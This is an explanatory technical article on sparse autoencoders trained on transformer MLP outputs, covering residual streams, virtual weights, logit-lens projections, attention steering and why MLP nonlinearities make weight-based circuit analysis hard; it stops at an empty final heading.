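# Sparse autoencoders on MLP outputs as a route to weight-based circuit analysis in transformers

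## What are sparse autoencoder features on MLP outputs?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one to break them into parts, called features, that a person can interpret. One feature might be active on Korean text, another on Polish surnames. The larger network is usually a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Researchers can apply SAEs to the outputs of a transformer's MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the sublayers that hold over half of its parameters.

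This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. Listing features is only the first step. The next is to find out which earlier features make a later one active, and what the later one changes in turn. One can measure these connections by running text through the model, or try to read them from the trained weights, which would cover every input at once. How much we can learn from the weights depends on the structure of the transformer.

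### The residual stream and the MLP

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with two sublayers. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP processes each position separately. Neither sublayer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its result to it:

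x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers. It does no processing itself but carries information between layers. After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the model's prediction of the next token.

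In its standard form the MLP computes

MLP(x) = W_out·σ(W_in·x)

Each row of W_in belongs to one neuron, and its dot product with x is that neuron's input. The function σ then acts on each neuron's input separately. A common choice is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each neuron adds its column of W_out, multiplied by its activation, to the MLP's output. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early SAE study from the AI company Anthropic, used a one-layer model with 512 neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream.

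### Why neurons make poor units

An MLP is hard to analyze neuron by neuron because many neurons are polysemantic, that is, they have no single meaning. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The main proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model stores thousands of features as directions in that space, some of them must overlap. A readout along one direction then picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. Interference is tolerable because most features are absent from most text. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives the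 smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of the variance of each feature unexplained.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues found this when they tried to train models that would not need decomposing afterwards, and they explain it with a model that has one on-off neuron. The data contain four mutually exclusive features, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the model predicts the right token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾·ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is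 ln 2, about 0.7. Training favors the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower. The group stopped trying to redesign the model and instead decomposed its activations after training.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE passes an activation vector y through one wide hidden layer and tries to reproduce it:

f = ReLU(W_enc·y + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec·f + b_dec

The vector f has one entry per feature, usually many more entries than y, and ŷ is the reconstruction. For a single feature i this comes to

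f_i = ReLU(e_i·y + b_i)

ŷ = b_dec + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + …

Here e_i, a row of W_enc, is the feature's encoder vector, the direction it reads. Its decoder vector d_i, a column of W_dec, is the direction it writes. The number f_i is the feature's activation. Training minimizes, on average over a very large set of activation vectors (eight billion for Bricken and colleagues), the loss

L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ·‖f‖₁

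The squared term penalizes reconstruction error. The other term, the sum of the activations, is a sparsity penalty that pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the trade-off between the two terms. Without a further constraint, an SAE could shrink every activation and lengthen the decoder vectors to match, which would leave ŷ unchanged and reduce the sparsity penalty almost to zero. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every decoder vector at length one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiplied each activation in the sparsity penalty by the length of its decoder vector.

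Newer designs separate deciding whether a feature is active from estimating how active it is. A TopK SAE keeps only the K largest activations. A JumpReLU SAE sets a feature's activation to zero if it is below that feature's learned threshold. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large public release of SAEs from Google DeepMind, used JumpReLU and penalized the number of active features directly.

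Encoder and decoder vectors of the same feature tend to point in similar directions, but they serve different purposes. Bricken and colleagues found three features for different kinds of base64 strings, a way of writing binary data as text. The decoder vectors were very similar, while the encoder vectors differed more in direction, which helps the SAE distinguish the three. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, therefore define a feature as the pair of vectors, whereas earlier work had usually identified it with the decoder vector alone. They also object to the common practice of labeling a feature by having a language model summarize the passages where the feature is most active, because such a label describes when the feature is active but not what it changes.

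The reconstruction is never exact. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance. Any account of the model in terms of SAE features leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

### Three places to train

One can train an SAE on any of three vectors around an MLP: the input x, the neuron activations σ(W_in·x), or the output W_out·σ(W_in·x). The choice determines which space the encoder and decoder vectors are in, and therefore what one can connect them to.

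An SAE on the MLP's input decomposes the residual stream at the point where the MLP reads it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained one at layer 15 of Pythia-410M, a small open model. Templeton and colleagues also chose the residual stream, halfway through their model, partly because it is narrower than the neuron layer and so takes less compute, and partly because they hoped to catch features that the model spreads across several layers. But the stream is less suited to tracing because it already mixes the contributions of every earlier sublayer. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that separate SAEs at two depths express the stream in two different sets of features, so subtracting one from the other does not directly show what the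 layers in between contributed.

*Towards Monosemanticity* used the neuron activations just after the ReLU. He et al. raise two objections to this site. First, an SAE on the neurons has roughly 4 to 16 times as many parameters as one on the MLP output. Second, because W_out maps many dimensions to few, some features may lie in its nullspace, so the neuron activity they describe would have no effect on the MLP's output.

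Neither problem arises at the MLP's output. The MLP adds its output vector to the residual stream, so each decoder vector is a direction in the stream, and the active features approximately add up to that output. He et al. recommend training on the outputs of the embedding, each attention layer and each MLP, which are all the components that write to the stream. They tested this on a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. One feature on the output of its first MLP activates when the current move is at square a-4 and flips the piece above it.

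SAEs of this kind now exist for much larger models. *Gemma Scope* includes them for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two of Google's open models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes them for every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Gemma models rescale the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and both teams trained their SAEs on the rescaled vector because it is the one that later layers receive.

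MLP outputs also have weaknesses as a site for SAEs. In the neuron layer, the individual axes are special because σ acts on each one separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that the output has no such privileged basis, so the analysis depends heavily on the directions the SAE finds. Poor directions can also be hard to notice. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions hurt the model's predictions less at MLP outputs than in the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because each MLP contributes only a small share of the stream, so even an error that is large relative to that output does little damage.

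### Circuits and virtual weights

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation that accounts for most of its behavior on some task. Its nodes can be SAE features and its edges the connections between them, and we must measure the strength of each connection.

An input-dependent method runs a prompt through the model and measures how much the earlier feature contributes to the later one on that prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues show the limits of this with a hypothetical feature for Polish surnames that drives a feature after the MLP on one prompt. That prompt alone can't show whether English surnames would also drive the later feature, or whether the Polish feature is active on other prompts where the later one is not. An average over many prompts doesn't describe any one of them. A weight-based connection is computed from the parameters alone, so it is input-invariant, meaning it is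 the same for every prompt.

Weight-based connections sometimes match the connections in a circuit traced on a prompt. For the prompt "The team completed all", *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports two strong weight-based connections that also appear in the traced circuit. But for another feature in the same example, the tokens with the strongest weight-based connections included "Penh" and "Gaulle", which are unrelated to how that feature behaves.

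The weight-based number follows from the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Suppose that a later component reads the stream x through a vector r, so that it receives r·x. Then

r·x = r·(embedding) + r·(attention outputs) + r·(MLP outputs)

Now take the output y of one of those MLPs and put its SAE reconstruction in its place:

r·y ≈ r·b_dec + f_1·(d_1·r) + f_2·(d_2·r) + …

Feature i contributes f_i·(d_i·r). The activation f_i changes with the input, but the dot product d_i·r, called the virtual weight, does not. Elhage and colleagues introduced the term for whole layers, where it means the output matrix of one layer multiplied by the input matrix of a later one, as if the two layers were directly connected.

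Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, a feature has the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8), and a later component reads from the stream with the vector (1, 0.5). The virtual weight between them is the dot product, 0.6·1 + 0.8·0.5 = 1.0. When the feature's activation is 3, it writes (1.8, 2.4) into the stream and adds 3 to the later component's input. A feature with the decoder vector (−0.6, 0.8) has a virtual weight of −0.2, so at the same activation it subtracts 0.6. Whether the later component becomes active depends on the sum of all such contributions and its own bias.

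The reading vector r can be the input weights of a neuron in a later MLP, the unembedding vector of a vocabulary token, or the encoder vector of an SAE on the residual stream or on a later MLP's input. It cannot be the encoder vector of an SAE on a later MLP's output, because that vector is applied to the MLP's output, and a dot product with it would skip the MLP's computation.

A virtual weight also covers only the direct path at one token position. Attention heads carry information to other positions through fixed matrices, but how much they carry depends on the attention pattern, which varies by prompt. Large virtual weights are not always useful. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found one whose only effect was to make the model's predictions worse.

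### Layer normalization

The derivation above omits a step. Most transformers normalize the stream before each sublayer reads it. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, the variant in Gemma, divides by the root mean square and does not subtract the mean. As Elhage and colleagues explain, everything except the division is a fixed operation that one can fold into the neighboring weights. The divisor, call it s, depends on the entire stream at that token. Once r has absorbed the fixed parts, feature i contributes

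f_i·(d_i·r) / s

If s is 2 on some token, the contribution of 3 in the example drops to 1.5. Every input to the component at that token is divided by the same s, so the division doesn't change a contribution's sign or its rank among the others. But it makes contributions hard to compare between tokens, or between paths that go through different normalization steps. Removing a feature also changes s, so the measured effect of an ablation may not exactly equal the contribution.

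Researchers handle normalization in several ways. He et al. treat the whole step as approximately linear. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* freezes the divisor s at its value on a given input, so the resulting numbers depend on that input. Liu and Deng normalize each decoder vector on its own, and check this choice by comparing the rankings with and without it. Turner et al. trained a model with no normalization layers, so their virtual weights are exact products of matrices. For models with normalization layers, weight-based analysis has to assume that s can be ignored, and a virtual weight then gives the strength of a connection up to a positive factor that varies from token to token.

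### Downstream effects and upstream causes

This makes it fairly easy to follow an MLP-output feature downstream by taking the dot product of its decoder vector with later weight vectors that read from the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that in a model's last MLP, a neuron's effect on the logits is a linear function of its activation, setting normalization aside. The same holds for a feature in that MLP's output.

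Going upstream, to what made the feature active, means going back through the MLP. Write u_n for the input weights of neuron n and w_n for its output vector. The feature's encoder vector then receives

e_i·y = sum over all neurons n of (e_i·w_n)·σ(u_n·x)

The numbers e_i·w_n are fixed and give the weight of each neuron in the feature. The term u_n·x splits into virtual weights from earlier features, as before. The activation function σ is applied between these two steps, so how a neuron responds to one earlier feature depends on what else is in x. This is why the upstream half of the problem is harder, and why Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict the MLP's output from its input.

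## What do the weights say about a feature's effects?

Virtual weights connect the decoder vector of an MLP-output feature to later components that read the residual stream, including the unembedding matrix and attention heads. A head's query and key matrices determine which tokens it attends to, and its output-value matrix determines what it carries over from them. Each of these matrices gives a different projection of the decoder vector.

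### Tokens that a feature promotes

Write v_t for the unembedding vector of token t. Leaving normalization aside, each unit of feature i's activation adds this much directly to the token's logit:

d_i·v_t

These numbers, computed for every token in the vocabulary, are the feature's logit weights. The feature most strongly promotes the tokens with the largest weights. Only the differences between the weights matter, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Bricken and colleagues therefore shifted each feature's logit weights to a median of zero. Their SAE was on neuron activations, so they also had to multiply each decoder vector by W_out before computing the logit weights. An SAE on the MLP's output doesn't need that step.

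"Towards Monosemanticity" describes a feature that is active on Arabic script. Most of its logit weights are near zero, but a small separate group of tokens, mainly for Arabic characters, has much higher weights. The paper points out that these weights could still overstate the feature's effect. They might be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, other features might already have made those tokens very unlikely, or normalization might be handled poorly. To test the effect, the researchers removed the feature and ran the rest of the model. Arabic tokens became less likely and a period became more likely, as one would expect if the feature promotes Arabic script. But this model has only one layer, so only normalization comes between the MLP and the unembedding.

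In a deeper model, the same calculation, called the logit lens, skips every layer between the feature and the output. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, applied it to residual-stream features at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and sorted them by the shape of their logit-weight distributions. Prediction features raise the logits of a recognizable set of tokens, such as verbs ending in "-ing". Suppression features mostly lower the logits of a set of tokens. Partition features raise the logits of about half of the vocabulary and lower the rest, according to whether a token begins with a space or a capital letter.

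A short list of a feature's top tokens can mislead. One feature's top tokens were pairs of capital letters after a space, but the full distribution showed that it promotes all-capital tokens in general. Another feature scored high on a statistical test for boys' names, but on inspection it promoted titles such as "Mr", suppressed words connected with women, and was often active on punctuation after "he" or "his".

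### How many features have coherent tokens?

Liu and Deng applied the idea to every layer of three models, using residual-stream SAEs from Gemma Scope and from Llama Scope, a similar release for Llama-3.1-8B. They compute four projections for each feature. Two concern attention and come later in this section. The other two concern tokens:

decoder–unembedding: N(d_i)·v_t

encoder–embedding: e_i·(embedding of t)

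N is the model's final normalization, applied to the decoder vector alone. The first projection scores the tokens that the feature promotes. The second scores the tokens that would help activate the feature because their embeddings lie along the direction it reads.

To decide whether a list of tokens is coherent, they started from 23 candidate metrics and kept three that overlap only moderately:

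- Levenshtein similarity measures how alike the top ten tokens are in spelling, by counting the edits needed to turn one into another.
- Cosine similarity measures how closely the embeddings of the top ten tokens point in the same direction.
- Top-100 entropy is low when a few of the top hundred tokens have much higher scores than the others.

A feature has to pass all three, and Liu and Deng call those that do semantic. At layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, one such feature promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", and another promotes "your" in several languages. For the decoder–unembedding projection they set each cutoff at the median of the layer two-thirds of the way through the model, then used the same cutoffs everywhere. For the other projection they calibrated on an early layer. The shares of features that passed, averaged over layers, were:

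| Model | Decoder–unembedding | Encoder–embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.6% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 8.9% |

These levels depend heavily on the cutoffs. About half of the Gemma features pass the decoder–unembedding test with cutoffs at the 25th percentile, but only a tenth do at the 75th. The pattern over depth is more robust and hardly changes across that range for this projection. As a further check, Llama-3-70B-Instruct classified features by whether their top five tokens shared one meaning. Its classifications agreed well with the metrics (a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). However, the check included only features that passed or failed all three tests, which left out the harder cases in between.

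In both Gemma models, the share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama, the decoder–unembedding share instead climbs from near zero to over 50% at the last layer, while the encoder–embedding share starts high and is negligible after the first third of the model.

Liu and Deng trace the difference to the embeddings. Gemma uses the same vectors to embed and unembed tokens, whereas Llama learns two separate sets. In Gemma, a feature that represents the current token will therefore look as if it predicts that token.

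Experiments with amplified features support this reading. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, took 100 features from each layer of the same two Gemma models, amplified each on the prompt "In my experience," and measured whether its top logit-lens tokens became more likely. The effect was almost zero in the first half of the layers and large in the last third. One feature at layer 8 had five top tokens that were all forms of "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". So in the early layers of a model with shared embeddings, a coherent list of top tokens often shows what the feature represents rather than what it predicts.

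### From the residual stream to MLP outputs

Liu and Deng's SAEs read the residual stream, so only part of their method applies to an SAE on MLP outputs. The part that analyzes what a feature writes to the stream applies directly, because in both cases the decoder vector is a direction in the stream that later layers read through the same weights. Their percentages may not hold for MLP outputs, because an SAE on a different vector learns different features.

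In a residual-stream SAE, e_i·(embedding) is a real part of the feature's input, because the token's embedding is one of the terms in the stream. In an MLP-output SAE, the same product skips the MLP's computation, so it does not show which tokens activate the feature. One can still calculate it, since the encoder vector and the embedding have the same number of entries, and the resulting list of tokens may look sensible. If the encoder vector is close to the decoder vector and the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the list will mostly repeat the tokens that the feature promotes.

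Transcoders avoid this problem because their encoders read the MLP's input. Dunefsky and colleagues project the token embeddings onto a feature's encoder vector to score each token, and call this de-embedding. For one transcoder feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for European surnames, mainly Polish ones. Even in the first MLP, the scores cover only the direct contribution of the token's own embedding, not what attention brings in from other tokens.

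Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested how well descriptions capture a feature's effect on the output, for both MLP and residual-stream SAEs. A language model described each feature using several methods, one of which drew on the feature's highest and lowest logit weights. Given a description and three sets of generated text, the same model then had to pick the set produced by amplifying that feature, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The best descriptions succeeded 45–50% of the time for MLP features (a group that includes some neurons) and about 66% for residual-stream features. The researchers suggest that MLP features are harder to steer with because a single MLP changes the residual stream only gradually.

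The tokens a feature promotes can also differ from the text that activates it. One MLP feature at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B activates on references to political events and milestones, but the tokens it promotes most are words for days, weeks and months. In a sample of 100 Gemma features, half of them from MLPs, descriptions of what activates a feature and what it promotes agreed in 41% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%.

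Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried to activate features that had never been active in a reference dataset, using prompts built from the features' output tokens. This worked for 62% of the residual-stream features but only 9% of the MLP features. Some of the remaining MLP features may never activate, but the gap is what one would expect if an MLP-output feature's writing direction reveals little about its input.

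### Testing the predictions by ablation

A token list computed from a feature's weights is a prediction that can be tested by removing the feature. Liu and Deng set a feature's activation to zero, which subtracts f_i·d_i from the stream, and measured how far the logit of its top token moved. They sampled 100 semantic features at each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested each feature on the prompt where it is most active. For comparison, they removed a second feature that was active at the same position, had a decoder vector of nearly the same length, and failed all three coherence tests. They found such a match for 51 to 99 of the 100 features at each layer.

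Removing the semantic feature moved the logit more than removing a matched feature did in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8–7.1, against 0.02–0.13 for the matched features. A change of 0.8 multiplies the token's odds relative to a token with an unchanged logit by about 2.2, and a change of 7.1 by about 1,200. In Gemma, the median was 1.4 at layer 5, 0.8 at layer 20 and 7.1 at layer 40, where only one block remains before the unembedding.

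The comparison is less even than the matching suggests. The size of what a feature writes is its activation times the length of its decoder vector, and Liu and Deng matched only the length. Lieberum and colleagues held every decoder vector at length one when they trained the Gemma SAEs, so matching on length rules out almost no potential partners in those SAEs. The semantic feature was also at its peak activation, while its partner only had to be active. The token was the semantic feature's top token, and there was no particular reason to expect the partner to affect it. Because the figures are absolute changes, they do not show whether removing the feature raised or lowered the logit. They do support the claim that the weights can be used to identify a token the feature strongly affects, even from layer 5 of a 42-layer model.

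Removing a feature cannot test the encoder–embedding projection, because it removes what the feature writes, whereas the projection concerns what activates the feature. Liu and Deng acknowledge this and rely on the language-model judge to evaluate the projection.

### Steering attention

An attention head computes a query from the stream at the current token t and a key from the stream at each token s that it could attend to. The attention score is the dot product of the two, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. Because both are linear in the stream, apart from normalization, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features. If feature i is active at t and feature j at s, they contribute

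f_i(t)·f_j(s)·(W_Q·d_i)·(W_K·d_j) / √d_head

The weights fix the product of the last two brackets. It shows whether feature i being active at one token makes the head attend more to tokens where feature j is active. The two features can come from different SAEs. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for pairs drawn from the embedding, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs.

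For their other two projections, Liu and Deng normalize each decoder vector on its own and compute the vectors W_Q·d_i and W_K·d_j for every head in the next layer. They then simulate a competition in which each feature, as a query, divides its attention among all the features in the SAE as keys. A query specialist gives more than 95% of its attention to ten keys in at least one head. A key hub receives on average more than 25% of the attention of its ten strongest queries. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of the features are query specialists and 6% are key hubs, compared with 10% and 1% in Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma's counts rise and fall with a period of two layers, which matches the model's alternation between local and full attention, while the counts don't oscillate in Llama, which has no such alternation.

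Removing these features changes attention. Liu and Deng measured the change in a specialist's attention pattern with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The median was 0.010–0.246 across layers, compared with at most 0.002 for the matched features. The specialist had the larger effect in 93–100% of pairs. For key hubs, they measured the average attention that later tokens pay to the hub's position. Removing a hub changed this average more than removing its partner in 88–98% of pairs, but the median change was at most 0.003. The experiment shows that the weights can be used to identify features that influence a given head, but it did not test whether a specialist attends to the particular keys predicted from the weights.

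Liu and Deng list several limits of the simulation:

- It makes each feature compete against the whole dictionary, 16,384 features in Gemma-2-9B and 32,768 in Llama, although only a few hundred might be active in a real forward pass.
- If an SAE splits one concept among several features, each of them gets only part of the score. They suggest that this and the larger dictionary help to explain Llama's low numbers.
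- They examined only the next layer's heads, so they would miss a feature that matters mainly to a later one.
- The model normalizes the whole stream and not each feature separately. In Gemma-2-9B the rankings of features with and without this step correlated at 0.88 or more on average.

The last check covers the rankings but not the percentages. Normalizing a decoder vector by itself scales it up as though the residual stream contained nothing else. The resulting larger scores make the simulated attention more concentrated, so this choice affects the percentage of specialists even if it doesn't affect the rankings.

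### What a head carries over

Once a head attends to a token, it reads the stream there, multiplies it by its output-value matrix W_OV and adds the result to the stream at the current token. Let A(t,s) be the attention from token t to token s. A feature active at s then contributes the following to a component that reads the stream at t through the vector r:

A(t,s)·f_i(s)·(r·W_OV·d_i)

The last bracket again comes from the weights alone. Liu and Deng have no such projection, but Ge and colleagues use it throughout their study of GPT-2 small. Here r can also be the encoder vector of an SAE on the attention layer's output, because everything in between is linear once the attention pattern is fixed.

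They use it to trace a feature in the second attention layer that is active inside square brackets. Its main source is a first-MLP feature that is active on the opening bracket. On average, 84% of that contribution passes through a single head. At three tokens inside the brackets, the contribution was between 103% and 314% of the later feature's activation. The figures exceed 100% because other features reduce the activation, chiefly one for the closing bracket that acts through the same head. The head attends to brackets whatever the current token is, mainly because of a fixed bias.

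One can also chain the projections. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does this for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". One head carries over information about the repeated name, and a later head uses it to select which name to copy. The paper multiplies the output-value matrix of the first head by the query and key matrices of the second to get a lookup table between features. A few feature pairs account for the attention scores along this path.

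### Effects that the projections miss

About three-quarters of Gemma's features have no coherent list of output tokens by Liu and Deng's criteria. Some of these steer attention, and as a group they tend to have stronger query and key scores than the other features. Others have effects that no list of tokens would describe. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identifies features that track a token's position in the text, and others tied to a part of the residual stream that regulates how spread out the model's predictions are. The criteria also miss features with a broad but regular effect. For example, Bloom and Lin's partition features, which divide the whole vocabulary in two, would probably fail the entropy test.

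Even a coherent list covers only the direct path to the output. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), unembedding a vector measures its direct effect, while measuring its indirect effect through later layers requires an intervention. The direct effect can also be misleading if later layers remove what an earlier one wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) demonstrates this in a four-layer model. According to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), later components in that model remove about 90% of one head's output, so most of what a vocabulary projection of that output describes never reaches the unembedding. Both works recommend pairing such projections with activation patching, which means replacing an activation during a run and measuring what changes.

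The indirect effect may also vary between texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that removing a feature always subtracts the same direction, scaled by the feature's activation, but that later attention layers and MLPs can turn this into different logit changes. It therefore collects a feature's effects across many contexts and tests whether they share one direction, fall into several groups or scatter.

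A feature's effects through later MLPs are the hardest to read from weights. The product W_in·d_i gives the amount a feature adds to each neuron's input, but not whether the neuron's output changes. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the input of a ReLU neuron. If the rest of the stream contributes −5, the neuron stays at zero and the feature has no effect through it. If the rest contributes 1, the feature raises the neuron's activation from 1 to 3.

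## Why is it hard to read from the weights how a feature is computed?

To find what activates an MLP-output feature, one has to go back through the MLP. Leaving aside normalization and bias terms, feature i's pre-activation, the number that decides whether it becomes active, is

a_i = e_i·MLP(x) = sum over all neurons n of (e_i·w_n)·σ(u_n·x)

Because σ changes the neurons' inputs, multiplying each neuron's weight in the feature (e_i·w_n) by the weight of an earlier feature j in that neuron (u_n·d_j) and adding up the products does not give a correct virtual weight through the MLP.

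### An example with two neurons

Suppose that two earlier features have activations x₁ and x₂, and that only two neurons drive the later feature:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The first neuron raises a and the second lowers it. Increasing x₁ increases the input to both, so its effect on a depends on which of them have a positive input.

| (x₁, x₂) | Neurons that are on | a | Slope of a in x₁ | x₁ times the slope | a minus its value without x₁ |
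|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | first | 2 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | both | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (0.5, 0) | second | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The slope is the change in a per unit change in x₁, for small changes. It is +1, 0 or −1 depending on the input, so no single number describes the connection from x₁ to a. Multiplying the weights and adding the products gives 1 − 1 = 0, which is wrong whenever only one of the neurons is on.

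The last two columns show two ways to measure what x₁ contributes at one particular input, and even these can differ. At (2, 0) the slope is zero, so by that measure x₁ contributes nothing, but setting x₁ to 0 changes a from −1 to 0. As x₁ falls from 2 to 0, the first neuron turns off halfway, and after that nothing cancels the effect of the second.

The weights do limit the slope of a in x₂. An increase in x₂ raises the input of the first neuron and lowers that of the second. Neither change can lower a, so the slope is always between 0 and 2. With ReLU neurons in general, the slope lies between the sum of the negative weight products and the sum of the positive ones. This range is informative if a feature depends on a few neurons whose products mostly have the same sign. If it depends on thousands with mixed signs, the range will usually be wide and include zero.

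### Features spread over many neurons

Most features seem to depend on many neurons, so a short list of neurons would not be enough to show how they are computed. In a replication of *Towards Monosemanticity* on another one-layer model, the SAE was trained on neuron activations, so each entry of a decoder vector corresponded to one neuron. Excluding features that were almost never active, about 92% were dense, meaning that the ten largest entries accounted for less than 35% of the decoder vector's squared length. About 4% depended mainly on one neuron and another 4% on roughly ten. The entries were still more uneven than they would be for a random direction, which suggests that the neurons are not an arbitrary way to divide up the space.

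In a newer study of a much larger model, Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*) looked for MLP-output SAE features that match a single neuron. Only 4.39% of features do, but they account for 19.2% of all feature activity. For these features, the matching neuron's input weights are a reasonable guide to what activates the feature. Some of the other features may combine only a few neurons, so more than 4.39% may be simple enough to analyze by hand.

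Dunefsky and colleagues say that SAE features are hard to connect across an MLP mainly because the features are dense combinations of neurons. Working out how a feature before the MLP affects one after it may require considering an infeasible number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

### Which neurons are on?

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, states the obstacle formally. Define for each neuron the ratio of its output to its input:

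m_n(x) = σ(u_n·x) / (u_n·x)

With this, the MLP becomes

MLP(x) = W_out·(m(x) ⊙ W_in·x)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For ReLU, every entry of m(x) is 1 or 0, according to whether the neuron is on. If we knew m(x), the rest of the MLP would be ordinary matrix multiplication, and we could read the connections off the product. To understand why one output feature appears and not another, we would want to express m(x) in terms of the input features. Sharkey argues that in a standard MLP this is circular. The only general way to find m(x) is to pass the input through the layer and see what comes out, and that is the computation we wanted to explain. He calls the construction of features in such layers "non-decomposable".

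We can read from the weights exactly when a single ReLU neuron is on. It is on when u_n·x is positive, and u_n·x is a sum of virtual weights times activations. Combinations of neurons are harder, because a layer with N neurons has up to 2^N patterns of on and off, each with its own set of connections, and we cannot tell from the weights which patterns occur in real text.

Many recent open models, including those in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, have gated MLPs, where the problem takes another form. Each neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector p and an "up" vector q, and its activation is

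σ(p·x)·(q·x)

Here σ is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. When p·x is large, the neuron therefore computes approximately the product (p·x)·(q·x), and the gradient of this product with respect to x is

(q·x)·p + (p·x)·q

Even when the gate is fully open, the effect of an earlier feature varies from token to token, because what the feature adds along p is multiplied by q·x, which can be negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strong activations fall into two groups of about equal size, one for each sign of q·x. When q·x is positive, the neuron responds roughly to the direction q + p. When q·x is negative, it responds to q − p, which is nearly perpendicular to q + p, so one gated neuron behaves like two neurons with different input directions.

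### Why gradients inherit the problem

A common way to measure a connection on a prompt is to multiply the earlier feature's activation by the gradient of the later feature with respect to it. For feature j before the MLP and feature i after it, this gives

f_j·(∂a_i/∂f_j) = f_j · sum over all neurons n of (e_i·w_n)·σ′(u_n·x)·(u_n·d_j)

where σ′ is the slope of σ, which for ReLU is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The first and last factors in the sum come from the weights, but the slope σ′ between them depends on the input. Dividing by f_j therefore doesn't leave a constant, as it would for an ordinary virtual weight, but another number that changes from prompt to prompt. Patching doesn't help with this, because it also describes the MLP only on the prompt that one patches.

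The formula also explains why one prompt is not enough to show how the Polish-surname feature imagined by Dunefsky and colleagues behaves in general. English surnames might activate the same later feature through neurons that were off on that prompt. On another prompt, other text might turn off the neurons that the Polish-surname feature acted through, or turn on neurons that counteract its effect.

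### Carrying the encoder vector back through the MLP

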